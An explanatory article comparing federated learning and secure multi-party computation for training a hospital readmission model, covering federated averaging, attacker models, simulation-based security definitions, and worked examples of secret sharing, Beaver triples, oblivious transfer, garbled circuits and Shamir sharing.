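# Federated learning and secure multi-party computation: what each protects, where cryptography enters, and why the guarantees differ

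## Training a model on data that cannot be pooled

Federated learning and secure multi-party computation (MPC) both let several organisations compute something from their combined data while each keeps its own records. Federated learning trains a shared model. Each data holder, called a client, uses its own records to compute a change to the model and sends this update to a central server. MPC, which is older and more general, is a family of cryptographic protocols that let several parties compute an agreed function of their private inputs and learn only its output. Both are called privacy-preserving, but they hide different information from different parties.

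Suppose three hospitals want to predict which patients will be readmitted within thirty days of discharge. None has enough patients to train a good model alone, and none may share its records with the others. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) treats medical records as a classic example of this problem, because even when there are many patients in total, their records are scattered across many health systems and hard to combine.

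The readmission model is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. One weight might set how much each earlier admission raises the predicted risk. Training searches for weights that make the formula fit past cases, and a loss function measures the misfit. A patient who returned within a week adds much more to the loss if the model predicted a 5 per cent risk than if it predicted 80 per cent. The gradient is a list with one number per weight, giving how steeply the loss rises or falls as that weight increases. Moving each weight slightly against its gradient lowers the loss, and training a neural network consists mostly of repeating this step. Computing the gradient over every record is slow, so programs usually use a small group of records, called a batch, for each step. After training, the weights stay fixed and doctors apply the model to new patients, which is called inference.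 The patients in the training data are mostly different people from those the model is later used on, and their data are exposed to different risks.

### One round of federated averaging

The name "federated learning" and its standard algorithm both come from Google, where McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, set out a training procedure that runs in rounds. The server sends the current model to the clients taking part. Each client trains it for a while on its own records and ends up with slightly different weights, which it sends back. The server then takes an average in which a client with more records counts for more:

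w = Σ (nₖ/n) · wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight that client k sends, nₖ is its number of records, and n is the total number of records across all clients in the round. The server sends out the averaged model, and the next round begins.

Suppose a model has a single weight, currently 0.4, and the third hospital does not take part in this round. The first hospital trains on data from 100 patients and gets 0.2. The second trains on data from 300 and gets 0.6. The new weight is (100/400) · 0.2 + (300/400) · 0.6 = 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5. An unweighted average would have left the weight at 0.4. Each round averages every weight in a real model this way, and the models that McMahan and colleagues trained had between about 200,000 and 5 million weights.

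Averaging two good neural networks can produce a bad one, because the loss function is not convex. McMahan and colleagues saw this when they averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random weights. When both models started from the same weights and trained separately on 600 images each, their average did clearly better on the full dataset than either model alone. Federated averaging relies on this result, so every client starts each round from the same model.

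The two basic variants differ in how much work a client does between messages. In FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), each client computes one gradient at the current model, and the server takes one step with the weighted average of the gradients. In FedAvg (federated averaging proper), each client takes several steps on its own before it reports. The round above could have been either. If it was FedSGD with a step size of 0.1, the first hospital's gradient was +2, since 0.4 − 0.1 · 2 = 0.2, and the second's was −2. Their weighted average is −1, and one step from 0.4 gives 0.5, the same answer as averaging the weights. A server with the old weight, the new weight and the step size can recover the gradient exactly, so a hospital gains no privacy in FedSGD by sending weights instead of gradients. Under FedAvg, the server has the weights from the start and end of local training,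 but not from the steps between. Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *The Federation Strikes Back*, a survey of attacks and defences, consider this surprisingly helpful where the data are sensitive, because it hides the model's intermediate states from a would-be attacker.

McMahan and colleagues added the extra local steps to reduce the number of rounds rather than to protect privacy, because phones have slow and intermittent connections. On a benchmark of handwritten digits split at random among 100 simulated clients, FedSGD took 626 rounds to reach 99 per cent accuracy, while FedAvg took 20 when each client made five passes over its data per round in batches of ten. The advantage shrank when most clients held only two of the ten digits. FedSGD then took 483 rounds and the same FedAvg setting took 229, but another FedAvg setting needed 1,000. The gain was far larger on a task closer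 to real use, predicting the next character in Shakespeare with each speaking role as a client, where FedSGD took 3,906 rounds and FedAvg took 41. FedAvg can thus reduce the number of rounds even when clients' data differ, but the saving is hard to forecast, and very long local training made some models stall or diverge. Hospitals should expect to tune FedAvg, because one with a large maternity unit and one that mostly treats the elderly will pull the weights in different directions.

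### Hospitals and phones, rows and columns

Three hospitals are a small federation. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) separates "cross-silo" learning, typically among 2 to 100 organisations, from "cross-device" learning, which may involve up to ten billion phones and similar devices. In a typical cross-device project, the server picks between 50 and 5,000 devices for each round, 5 per cent or more are expected to drop out, and each phone will probably take part only once in a given task. A hospital is nearly always online, the server can address it by name, and it may take part in every round. This makes the engineering easier, but it also gives whoever runs the server a long series of updates computed on the same patients' data, whereas a phone would have contributed only one update.

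Zhao and colleagues describe a federation of 20 hospital sites that trained a model to estimate how much oxygen COVID-19 patients in emergency departments would need over the next 24 and 72 hours.

The data can also be split in two ways. A horizontal split divides a table between its rows, so the parties hold the same kinds of facts about different people, as our three hospitals do. A vertical split divides it between its columns, so the parties hold different facts about the same people, as when a hospital has their diagnoses and a bank has their finances. Data on phones is split horizontally, while data held by institutions may be split either way. The averaging formula assumes a horizontal split, because in a vertical one no party has the complete records needed to train the whole model. With vertically split data, the parties must first find out which people they have in common, which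 is itself sensitive information, and then exchange intermediate results during training.

The term "federated learning" has recently broadened. In the more familiar sense, used in a European Union (2025) briefing on the technique, raw records stay with the client, which sends only gradients or weights. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's newer system for its Android keyboard, in which the phone no longer computes gradients. Instead, it uploads encrypted training data that only publicly listed programs running inside protected server hardware can decrypt. Google still calls this federated learning, under a 2024 definition based on the client's control over its data rather than where the computation happens.

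### Two millionaires, and what followed

MPC began with a puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing anything else about their wealth. Andrew Yao posed it in 1982, in *Protocols for Secure Computations*, as a special case of a general question: can m people, each holding one private number, compute a function f(x₁, …, xₘ) by talking only among themselves, without unduly giving away their numbers? The hospitals could ask this about something as simple as their total readmissions last year, which each might want to know without revealing its own count. They could also ask it about training, where the function would take three sets of patient records and return a set of weights.

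*Completeness theorem for protocols with honest majority* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1987) gave a general method for turning the description of any such task into a protocol that reveals nothing beyond the result, provided most of the parties are honest. *Completeness theorems for non-cryptographic fault-tolerant distributed computation* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, 1988) proved a version that relies on private channels between the parties rather than on the difficulty of any mathematical problem, and gave exact limits. If all n parties follow the protocol, no group smaller than n/2 learns anything extra. If some may cheat, the group must be smaller than n/3. This protects three hospitals against one that snoops but not one that cheats. According to Lindell's *Secure Multiparty Computation* (2021), adding a broadcast channel, on which everyone is sure to receive the same message,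 extends the protection to any cheating minority, and so to one hospital in three.

These results were theoretical, and for years the protocols ran too slowly to be useful. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) dates the first notable general-purpose implementation to 2004. That implementation took over seven seconds to find the median of two sorted lists of ten numbers each, and the book puts the speed-up since then at more than five orders of magnitude. In what is widely considered the first commercial application of MPC, Danish sugar-beet farmers auctioned production contracts without showing their bids to the country's only processor.

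Federated learning developed separately from MPC, among engineers who wanted to use data stored on phones but had limited bandwidth. McMahan and colleagues circulated their paper in 2016 and presented it at a conference in 2017. They mentioned MPC only at the end, as an interesting direction for future work, but in a footnote they already cited a protocol by Google colleagues for securely adding up clients' updates. The two lines of work have overlapped since then.

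### Who might attack, and what they would learn

Both fields classify attackers by what they are willing to do. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but studies every message it receives. Evans and colleagues give a realistic case in which the participants are trustworthy today but cannot promise that nobody will break into their storage later. A malicious party departs from the protocol whenever that helps. For example, a malicious server might send a hospital a model altered so that the hospital's update reveals more than usual, or a malicious hospital might send false updates to spoil the model for everyone. Lindell adds an intermediate type, the covert adversary, who will cheat but has something to lose if caught. Hospitals with reputations to protect may fit this description better than either of the others.

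In a small federation, parties can collude to recover another party's weight. Suppose the third hospital rejoins the earlier round with 100 patients and a local weight of 1.0. The average over all 500 patients is then (20 + 180 + 100)/500 = 0.6, which the server must send to all three hospitals. If the first two share their values and know how many patients the third has, they can multiply 0.6 by 500, subtract their own 20 and 180, and divide by 100 to get the third hospital's exact weight. They can do this without breaking the protocol or intercepting any messages. In a federation of 1,000 participants, the other 999 would all have to collude to recover one participant's weight this way.

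An attacker can use an update for three kinds of attack. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker recovers training records, or parts of them, from the update. McMahan and colleagues warned of this in their first paper. If a model's input is a list of the words a user has typed, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words those were. The same holds for a simple readmission model whose input is a list of diagnosis codes. Gradient inversion, which searches for records that would have produced the observed update, extends the idea to images and larger networks.

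Membership inference has a narrower aim, which is to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data. This can be harmless if the model was trained on a whole city, but damaging if it was trained only on patients of an HIV clinic, because membership then reveals a diagnosis. In property inference, the attacker learns something about a client's data that the model was never meant to capture. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, showed that an ordinary participant can carry out both attacks. They inferred whether exact data points, such as specific locations, were in other participants' data. While a model was being trained only to classify faces by gender, they could also tell when a specific person first appeared in the photographs. A hospital might use the same approach to learn that a competitor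 had begun admitting a new group of patients.

Federated systems commonly encrypt updates on their way to the server, which keeps eavesdroppers on the network from reading them and exposes tampering in transit. But in the basic scheme the server has to decrypt each update before averaging them, so it holds every hospital's contribution in plain form. The hospitals also receive the averaged model in readable form, because they need it for the next round. Ordinary encryption is designed to protect a sender and receiver who trust each other from outsiders, but the three hospitals also need protection from the receiver. Evans and colleagues take secure channels between every pair of parties for granted, as something easy to arrange, and build MPC on top of them.

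## What each method promises

MPC defines exactly what a protocol must keep secret, while plain federated learning specifies where the records stay. This section sets out the MPC definition first and then compares federated learning against it.

### The ideal world and the simulator

"Learns nothing" is hard to define. Lindell's (2017) tutorial on security proofs, *How To Simulate It*, gives the example of an eavesdropper who already knows that an encrypted message is in English. No encryption scheme can remove that knowledge, so a definition cannot require that the eavesdropper know nothing about the message. A list of forbidden outcomes works no better. Evans and colleagues call this a laundry list and object that nobody could tell when it was complete.

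Cryptographers instead compare the protocol with an imaginary ideal world, in which each hospital privately sends its input to a completely trusted third party that computes the agreed function f and returns the result. An attacker who controls some of the hospitals in this ideal world sees only those hospitals' inputs and the results they receive. In the real world, the hospitals have no such third party and exchange messages instead. The protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve no more in the real world than in the ideal one.

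For honest-but-curious parties, this comes down to what they see. A party's view consists of its own input, the random numbers it drew and every message it received. Suppose a coalition C pools its views. The protocol is private against C if some efficient program, called a simulator, can produce a convincing imitation of those views from the coalition's own inputs and outputs alone:

Sim({xᵢ, yᵢ : i ∈ C}) ≈ {Viewᵢ : i ∈ C}

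Here xᵢ is party i's input and yᵢ is its prescribed output. The sign ≈ means that no efficient program can tell the imitation from the real thing, except with a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/p(κ) for every polynomial p as the security parameter κ (roughly, the key length) grows. A coalition that could have written the messages itself learns nothing from receiving them beyond its own inputs and outputs. The condition must hold for all possible inputs and for every coalition that the protocol is supposed to withstand.

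A small protocol shows what a simulator does. Hospitals A, B and C want to compute their total readmissions, which they know to be below 1,000. Their counts are 120, 310 and 95. A draws a random number from 0 to 999, say 700, adds its count and passes 820 to B. B adds 310 to get 1,130, subtracts 1,000 and passes 130 to C. C adds 95 and returns 225 to A. A subtracts 700, adds 1,000 because the result is negative, and announces 525.

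B received 820. A drew its mask at random, so B was equally likely to receive any number from 0 to 999, whatever A's count was. A simulator for B can draw a random number and attach the total. The same goes for C. A simulator for A has the mask and the total, so it can compute the 225. Two hospitals that collude will learn the third one's count, but they could have found it anyway by subtracting their own counts from the total, and a simulator can do the same.

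Suppose a fourth hospital, D, with 60 readmissions, joins the end of the chain. A knows that it sent 820 to B, and C knows that it received 130 from B, so together they can work out that B had 310. From the total of 585 and their own counts, they could have worked out only that B and D had 370 between them. No simulator can supply B's count from that information, so the protocol fails against that pair, although it still protects every hospital from any single snoop.

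Randomness complicates the comparison, and training a neural network usually involves it, because programs pick starting weights and batches at random. Lindell describes a function that should give each of two parties its own random sample of their combined data, and a faulty protocol that gives both the same sample. Each party's view looks normal, but each knows exactly what the other received. For such functions, the definition therefore compares the coalition's views together with everyone's outputs, which exposes the fault.

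### Correctness, and parties who cheat

A protocol in which nobody sends anything satisfies the privacy condition perfectly and is useless. The definition therefore needs a guarantee of correctness as well. For a function without randomness, Lindell states it as a separate condition for two parties, and for n parties it reads:

Pr[output(x₁, …, xₙ) ≠ f(x₁, …, xₙ)] ≤ μ(κ)

The left side is the probability that the parties end up with a wrong answer, and μ is a negligible function.

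Both conditions, as they stand, assume that everyone follows the protocol. Lindell calls this a very weak model of an attacker, because a party that departs from the protocol even slightly may be able to break it completely. In one of Lindell's examples, a party that should learn only one of two secrets can learn both by choosing its random values incorrectly, and the other party cannot tell.

The ring of hospitals has a similar weakness. Hospital A could wait until it knew the true total and then announce 600 instead. It could not do this in the ideal world, because it would have to hand over its own count before learning anything. It could shift the total by lying about that count, but it could not choose the total. The stricter definition for malicious parties rules out A's trick by requiring that a cheater can achieve nothing in the real world that it could not also achieve in the ideal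 world through its choice of input.

Even then, a party can lie about its input. If C reports 195 readmissions instead of 95, the trusted third party will add the numbers correctly and return 625. Correctness means that the output is right for the inputs the parties chose to enter. A cheater may also be able to learn the result and withhold it from the others. Evans and colleagues explain that protocols against malicious parties typically allow this, an arrangement called "security with abort", because for some functions no protocol can prevent it.

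### What plain federated learning promises

Plain federated learning promises data locality, meaning that the raw records stay with the client. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) repeats a definition from earlier work, which adds that the updates should be focused on the learning task and that the server is meant to combine them immediately. This definition does not limit what someone could infer from the updates.

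*Federated Optimization* (2016) made an early argument for federated learning: the updates can never contain more information than the raw data, and will generally contain much less. The first claim follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem that computing on data cannot add information about the people in them. But the theorem sets only an upper limit, which even a complete copy of the records would satisfy. The claim that updates contain much less is plausible for a large hospital and a small model, but it does not follow from the theorem. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Kairouz and colleagues repeat both claims, then state that the baseline method carries no formal guarantee of privacy.

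Data locality still has practical value. A thief who breaks into the central server finds no archive of patient records, and the server doesn't need to keep updates for long. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), on Google's phone keyboard, treats this as part of data minimisation, which means collecting only what a computation needs, combining it as early as possible, discarding it as soon as possible and restricting access throughout. Some of that depends on the operator's policies, because the hospitals couldn't tell if the server kept a copy of every update.

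Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), count any change to the data as minimisation if it reduces the information available to some adversary. Federated learning clearly meets this standard. But the standard accepts a reduction of any size, whereas the simulation definition allows no leakage beyond the output.

### Federated learning under the same test

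Suppose the hospitals want to reveal only the finished model. Plain federated learning reveals much more, because the server can inspect every client's update in every round. It would meet the security definition used in secure multi-party computation only if a simulator could reconstruct all of these updates from the finished model.

A single round is enough to show that no such simulator exists. In the earlier example, the server combined a weight of 0.2 from a hospital with 100 patients and a weight of 0.6 from one with 300, and got 0.5. Suppose this was the last round, so 0.5 is the finished model. With different patients, the same hospitals might have sent 0.8 and 0.4, which also average to (100/400) · 0.8 + (300/400) · 0.4 = 0.5. A simulator that is given only the 0.5 and the patient numbers receives the same input in both cases. If it produces the pair 0.2 and 0.6 with probability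 p, it can produce 0.8 and 0.4 with probability at most 1 − p, so in at least one of the cases it is wrong at least half the time. That error is far from negligible, and anyone who compares the simulator's output with the real messages will notice it.

The clients also fail the test, though they see less. A hospital that takes part in fifty rounds receives fifty versions of the model, and the first forty-nine cannot be computed from the last.

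*Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, published by the US standards agency NIST, states that federated averaging does not provide input privacy, because the server receives each individual update. A cryptographic protocol that revealed only the average would hide those updates from the server.

Failing the test means that no general guarantee applies, so the hospitals have to find out by experiment how much an update reveals for their own kind of model and data. It does not prove that any patient has been harmed. The protocol would fail even if each hospital also announced only whether its number of readmissions was odd or even, a disclosure to which few patients would object.

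### Is it MPC with a generous output?

Plain federated learning can count as MPC if the updates and averaged models are treated as part of the output. The definition leaves the choice of f open, so the hospitals could declare that the output includes every update, delivered to the server, and every averaged model, delivered to everyone. Evans and colleagues allow for trusted third parties of this kind, which they call reactive. Such a party interacts with the others over many rounds and keeps its own private state in between, like the dealer in a poker game. The simulator then receives the updates as part of the output and only has to copy them into the imitation view.

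The reading is formally correct, but any protocol can pass on these terms. Three hospitals could email their complete records to the server and still pass, provided they had declared the records to be the output. The objection is useful because it moves the disagreement to the choice of f, which people who know no cryptography can judge. Suppose the hospitals could hire a perfectly honest third party. If they would instruct it to give the server each hospital's update after every round, plain federated learning gives them what they want, as long as everyone follows the protocol. If they would instruct it to release only the averages, or only the finished model, they need something more.

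If the server may be malicious, an accurate declared output must also include the hospital's update on whatever model the server chooses in each round, because the server can send the hospital any weights. A hospital willing to release its update on the real shared model might well refuse to release its updates on these other models.

MPC designers can also choose what to reveal. Song, Wu and colleagues (2020) survey ways to train models on several parties' data in *SoK*. They describe MPC-based training as hiding even the intermediate results, and note that it can potentially keep the model itself private. If a designer revealed each hospital's gradient after every step, perhaps to save time, the system would leak about as much as federated learning does. It would still count as MPC for the function f that it computed, so the label guarantees little unless f is specified.

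### Where the promises come apart

Kairouz and colleagues distinguish how the parties compute the function f from what its output reveals. Input privacy requires that nobody learn more about another party's data during the computation than the agreed output implies. Output privacy requires that the output reveal little about any one person.

Writers do not use "input privacy" consistently. *Enhancing Privacy in AI* (Pentyala, 2025), a dissertation on combining privacy techniques, calls federated learning a popular approach to it. Its definition treats two conditions as one: that data holders need not disclose their raw data, and that nobody else learns anything about them. Plain federated learning meets only the first. *Privacy attacks in federated learning* (2024), by the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, uses "inputs" to mean the model updates, whereas in MPC training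 the inputs would normally be the patient records. A hospital promised input privacy should ask which inputs the supplier means.

An MPC protocol can satisfy input privacy and still let one party work out another's input from the result. Suppose two hospitals use a flawless protocol to compute the mean of their infection counts. If one holds 10 and the mean is 12, it can calculate that the other holds 2 · 12 − 10 = 14. This does not violate input privacy, because a simulator given only the 10 and the 12 could do the same subtraction. The leak comes from the choice of function, so better cryptography would not prevent it. With a third hospital and the same mean, the first would learn only that the other two had 26 between them. If no other hospital can take part, the two could add noise to the result or decide not to compute it.

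Choosing a safe function takes work outside the protocol, and Evans and colleagues list it among the main difficulties of using MPC in practice. When Boston employers pooled salary data through an MPC tool for a study of pay gaps, the organisers held a series of meetings to explain the risks and benefits of taking part to stakeholders.

A hospital might join a federated round with a single patient, perhaps its only one with a rare disease. Data locality holds, since the record never leaves the building, but the hospital computes its update from that record alone. A reconstruction attack on the update would therefore have only one record to recover, and whoever runs the server would know this, because the weighted average requires each hospital's patient count. MPC would hide the update, but an unusual patient could still leave a trace in the finished model.

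Data can also leave the building and stay secret. In the systems that Pentyala builds, hospitals would split their records into random-looking secret shares and send these to outside computing servers. This gives up data locality in the plain sense, but unless enough servers collude, the shares reveal nothing about the records. A central database that received every record openly, but published only statistics with enough noise added, would have output privacy without data locality or input privacy. NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* accordingly treats input and output privacy as separate parts that a complete system has to combine.

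Anonymity has two meanings here. In the Gboard paper, data anonymisation means that the final released result reveals nothing unique to an individual, which is close to output privacy. The everyday meaning is that nobody can tell whose data they are looking at. Secure shuffling offers clients a version of this by giving the server all their messages in random order, so that it cannot link a message to its sender except through what the message contains. That exception may matter little among a million phones, but if only one of three hospitals has a maternity unit, the server could probably guess which one sent an update that changed the weights for complications of pregnancy. The server would also still have the full update, so shuffling alone would not give the hospital input privacy. The law has separate tests for whether such an update counts as anonymous.

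## How secure multi-party computation works on hidden data

The ring of hospitals in the last section could only add numbers. Training a model also requires multiplication, and every intermediate result has to stay hidden until the end. Many MPC systems for machine learning do this with secret sharing. They split each number into random-looking pieces, give every party one piece, and do the arithmetic on the pieces.

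### Splitting a number

Suppose hospital A holds the number 7, perhaps a patient's count of earlier admissions. The hospitals calculate modulo 101, meaning they add or subtract 101 until a result lies between 0 and 100. To split 7 into three secret shares, A draws two random numbers in that range, 60 and 83, and chooses a third that brings the total to 7. The third is 66, because 60 + 83 + 66 = 209 and 209 − 202 = 7. A keeps 60 and sends 83 to B and 66 to C.

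B and C can pool their shares and get 83 + 66 = 149, or 48 modulo 101. If A's share is 60, A's secret is 7. If it is 61, the secret is 8. Each of the 101 possible secrets fits exactly one value of the missing share, and A was equally likely to send the pair 83 and 66 whatever its secret was. B and C therefore learn nothing about A's secret, and a faster computer would not help them.

Now B shares the number 5 as 20, 91 and 96. To add the two secrets, each hospital adds its own two shares, without sending any messages. This gives 80 for A, 73 for B and 61 for C, which sum to 214, or 12 modulo 101. The hospitals can also multiply a secret by a number that everyone knows, since each can multiply its own share by that number.

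### Multiplying with a Beaver triple

Multiplying two secrets is harder because the product of 60 + 83 + 66 and 20 + 91 + 96 includes terms such as 60 · 91, for which A holds one factor and B the other. In 1991 the cryptographer Donald Beaver found a solution that uses up a prepared set of numbers, now called a Beaver triple. The triple consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c, all split into shares so that no hospital knows any of them. Let a = 3, b = 4 and c = 12.

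Each hospital subtracts its share of a from its share of 7 and announces the result. The announcements add up to 7 − 3 = 4. The hospitals do the same with b and the 5, and get 1. MPC papers call this "opening" a number. Since 7 is a + 4 and 5 is b + 1, the product is

(a + 4)(b + 1) = c + 4·b + 1·a + 4·1 = 12 + 16 + 3 + 4 = 35

The 4 and the 1 are now public, so each hospital can compute its part of this sum from its own shares of a, b and c. One hospital, here A, also adds the final 4 · 1.

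| | A | B | C | Total modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of the first secret | 60 | 83 | 66 | 7 |
| Shares of the second secret | 20 | 91 | 96 | 5 |
| Shares of a | 50 | 10 | 44 | 3 |
| Shares of b | 33 | 70 | 2 | 4 |
| Shares of c | 90 | 15 | 8 | 12 |
| Announced: first secret minus a | 10 | 73 | 22 | 4 |
| Announced: second secret minus b | 88 | 21 | 94 | 1 |
| Shares of the product | 74 | 2 | 60 | 35 |

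Opening the 4 is safe because a is random and unknown. Anyone who sees the 4 learns that the secret is a + 4, but a could equally well be any number from 0 to 100, and so could the secret. A simulator like the one described in the last section would draw random numbers in place of the 4 and the 1. Each mask is safe to use only once. If the hospitals used the same a to mask a 7 and later a 9, they would open 4 and 6, and everyone would know that the two secrets differ by 2.

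Triples do not depend on anyone's data, so the hospitals can get them before training begins. Evans and colleagues call this the preprocessing phase. The simplest source is an outside dealer who makes the triples and hands out the shares. The dealer never sees a patient record, but if the dealer told hospital B that a was 3, B could add 3 to the opened 4 and recover the 7. Hospitals that trust no dealer can make triples together, using either homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, or oblivious transfer.

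### Oblivious transfer and garbled circuits

In oblivious transfer, a sender holds two messages and a receiver picks one. The receiver learns nothing about the other message, and the sender does not learn which one the receiver picked. One way to build it uses public-key encryption. The receiver sends two public keys but holds the private key for only one. The sender encrypts one message under each key, and the receiver can decrypt only the one it picked. A dishonest receiver could hold both private keys, so practical protocols make the receiver derive the two public keys in a way that prevents this.

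Suppose A holds 3, B holds 4, and they want shares of the product. In binary, B's 4 is 100. For the leading digit, which stands for four, A draws a random number, 50, and offers two messages, 50 and 50 + 3 · 4 = 62. B's digit is 1, so B picks 62. A records −50, which is 51 modulo 101. The two shares add up to 51 + 62 = 113, which is 12 modulo 101. For each of the other two digits, which are 0, B picks A's random number alone, which cancels what A records. B has seen only numbers that A masked, and A has learned none of B's digits. The three hospitals can make a whole triple by running this procedure between every pair of them.

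Public-key operations are slow, and training can use up millions of triples. Implementations therefore run a small number of oblivious transfers with public keys, typically 128, and extend them into millions more with fast symmetric ciphers.

Oblivious transfer is also one of the two ingredients of garbled circuits, an older technique that Yao presented in a talk in 1986. Garbled circuits let two parties compute any function written as a circuit of logic gates. One party, the garbler, draws two long random labels for every wire in the circuit, one for 0 and one for 1. For an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, the garbler prepares four ciphertexts, one for each combination of inputs. Each contains the correct output label, encrypted under the two matching input labels. The garbler shuffles the four ciphertexts and sends them to the other party, the evaluator, along with the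 labels for the garbler's own input bits.

The evaluator still needs labels for its own bits, and gets them by oblivious transfer. The garbler cannot just send both labels for each of those wires, because the evaluator could then open more than one of a gate's four ciphertexts and begin to work out the garbler's bits. With one label per input wire, the evaluator can open exactly one ciphertext, which yields one output label. It cannot tell whether this label means 0 or 1, but can use it to open the next gate. At the end, the garbler discloses what the final labels mean.

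A garbled circuit needs a fixed number of rounds of messages, however long the computation, whereas secret sharing needs a round for every layer of multiplications that depends on the one before. But garbling works bit by bit, which makes multiplying large numbers inefficient, so some systems use secret sharing for arithmetic and switch to garbled circuits for comparisons. A malicious garbler could also garble a different function, one that outputs the evaluator's data, and the evaluator couldn't tell because the ciphertexts look random. One remedy is for the garbler to prepare many copies and open the ones the evaluator picks at random for inspection.

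### Fractions, comparisons and the sigmoid

Shares are whole numbers, but most weights and probabilities are fractions, so programs use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores a fraction as a whole number at an agreed scale. At a scale of 100, 0.25 becomes 25 and 0.40 becomes 40. Their product is 1,000, which stands for 0.10 only at a scale of 10,000, so the parties must divide by 100 before they go on. Otherwise the numbers would soon exceed even the modulus of around 2⁶⁴ that real systems use instead of 101.

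Parties can't reliably divide a shared number by each dividing their own share. Suppose the hospitals hold 20 as the shares 60, 83 and 79, and want to divide it by 10. If each divides its own share and rounds down, they get 6, 8 and 7, which add up to 21 instead of 2. The original shares total 222, and the surplus 202 would normally drop out, but dividing the shares shrinks the surplus along with the 20, so it no longer does. To divide the number, the parties usually need another prepared random mask and accept a small rounding error.

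Comparisons take more computation than additions or multiplications. By convention, the upper half of the range stands for negative numbers, so 100 means −1. Whether a shared number is negative depends on all its shares, so no hospital can tell from its own. The parties generally have to convert the number into shares of its separate bits, which takes dozens of small multiplications for a 64-bit number. A garbled circuit needs about one AND gate per bit to compare two numbers. ReLU, the function most often used between the layers of a neural network, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. It takes one comparison, which produces a hidden 0 or 1, and one multiplication by that result. A layer with a thousand ReLUs needs a thousand comparisons for every patient.

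The parties also have to compute both branches of any "if" that depends on hidden data, then select the right answer with a hidden bit. If they ran one branch for patients over 65 and another for everyone else, they would see which branch ran and learn whether the patient was over 65.

Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, uses the sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) to turn a score t into a probability. The exponential and the division can't be reduced to a few additions and multiplications, so designers usually replace the sigmoid with a simpler function. The line ½ + t/4 is very close to the sigmoid near zero. At t = 0.4 it gives 0.6, and the true value is 0.599. At t = 4 it gives 1.5, which is not a valid probability. Cutting the line off at 0 and 1 fixes this but requires two comparisons. The hospitals have to choose an approximation before they start, because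 one that fails on their sickest patients will produce a worse model even if the protocol is secure.

### One step of training

Suppose each hospital contributes one patient's record to a batch. The readmission model has a single weight, which multiplies the patient's number of earlier admissions, x. The outcome y is 1 if the patient came back within thirty days and 0 otherwise. After earlier training steps, the weight is 0.4, but it exists only as shares. Each hospital splits its patient's x and y into shares and sends them out. The hospitals then compute the following using only shares.

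| | A's patient | B's patient | C's patient | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier admissions, x | 1 | 2 | 3 | The patient's own hospital |
| Outcome, y | 0 | 1 | 1 | The patient's own hospital |
| Score, t = 0.4 · x | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | Nobody |
| Prediction, p = ½ + t/4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Nobody |
| Error, p − y | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.2 | Nobody |
| Gradient, (p − y) · x | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | Nobody |

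Even A does not see the prediction for its own patient, because it does not know the weight. The three gradients add up to −0.6, so their average is −0.2. With a step size of 0.5, the weight moves from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.5. The exact sigmoid would have moved it to about 0.52.

Each patient's data requires two multiplications of hidden numbers, one for the score and one for the gradient. The batch uses six Beaver triples, and the hospitals open twelve masked numbers, plus a few more when they rescale fractions. The opened numbers all look random. The hospitals know the formula, the step size and the batch size from the start. The average gradient and the new weight stay in shares, and the next step starts from those shares. In FedSGD, the server would have received the 0.6 from A directly.

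The hospitals do not open the weight after each step, because if everyone saw it go from 0.4 to 0.5, B and C could work out the average gradient, subtract their own contributions and find that A's was 0.6. A patient fits that number only if they had one earlier admission and did not return, or had six and did return. When training ends, the hospitals can open the final weights, or keep them in shares and use them to make predictions on hidden patient data.

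### How many parties can collude

Splitting the 7 into three shares hides it from any two colluding hospitals, and the multiplication keeps it hidden as long as a dealer supplies the triples. Neither protection assumes that some problem is hard to compute. Parties that make the triples without a dealer usually need such an assumption, but if most of them are honest, they can avoid it by sharing numbers in a different way.

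Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme hides a number as the value of a line at zero. To share 7 among three hospitals, hospital A draws a random slope, say 20, and computes 7 + 20·z modulo 101 at z = 1, 2 and 3. This gives the shares 27, 47 and 67, one for each hospital. Any two hospitals can reconstruct the line and recover 7, but a single share reveals nothing about the number. Hospital B shares 5 in the same way with a slope of 10, which gives 15, 25 and 35. Each hospital then multiplies its two shares, and the results are 1, 64 and 22 modulo 101. These lie on a parabola whose value at zero is the product of the two hidden numbers. Three points determine the parabola, so the hospitals can combine their results to get 3 · 1 − 3 · 64 + 1 · 22 = −167, which is 35 modulo 101.

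To keep the 35 hidden, each hospital splits its own product into shares along a fresh random line, and the hospitals combine the new shares with the same multipliers, 3, −3 and 1. They then hold shares of 35 that lie on a line again, ready for the next multiplication, without anyone having to prepare a triple.

The curve must have degree t to withstand t colluding parties, because t points do not determine a curve of that degree. Multiplying two such curves gives one of degree 2t, which the parties need 2t + 1 points to recover. The method therefore works when fewer than half of the parties collude, the n/2 limit from the first section, so two colluding hospitals out of three can read everything.

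The limit on malicious parties (n/3, or n/2 with a broadcast channel) applies to protocols that always deliver a result. If the hospitals accept that a cheater can halt the computation, they can withstand one malicious hospital out of three without a broadcast channel.

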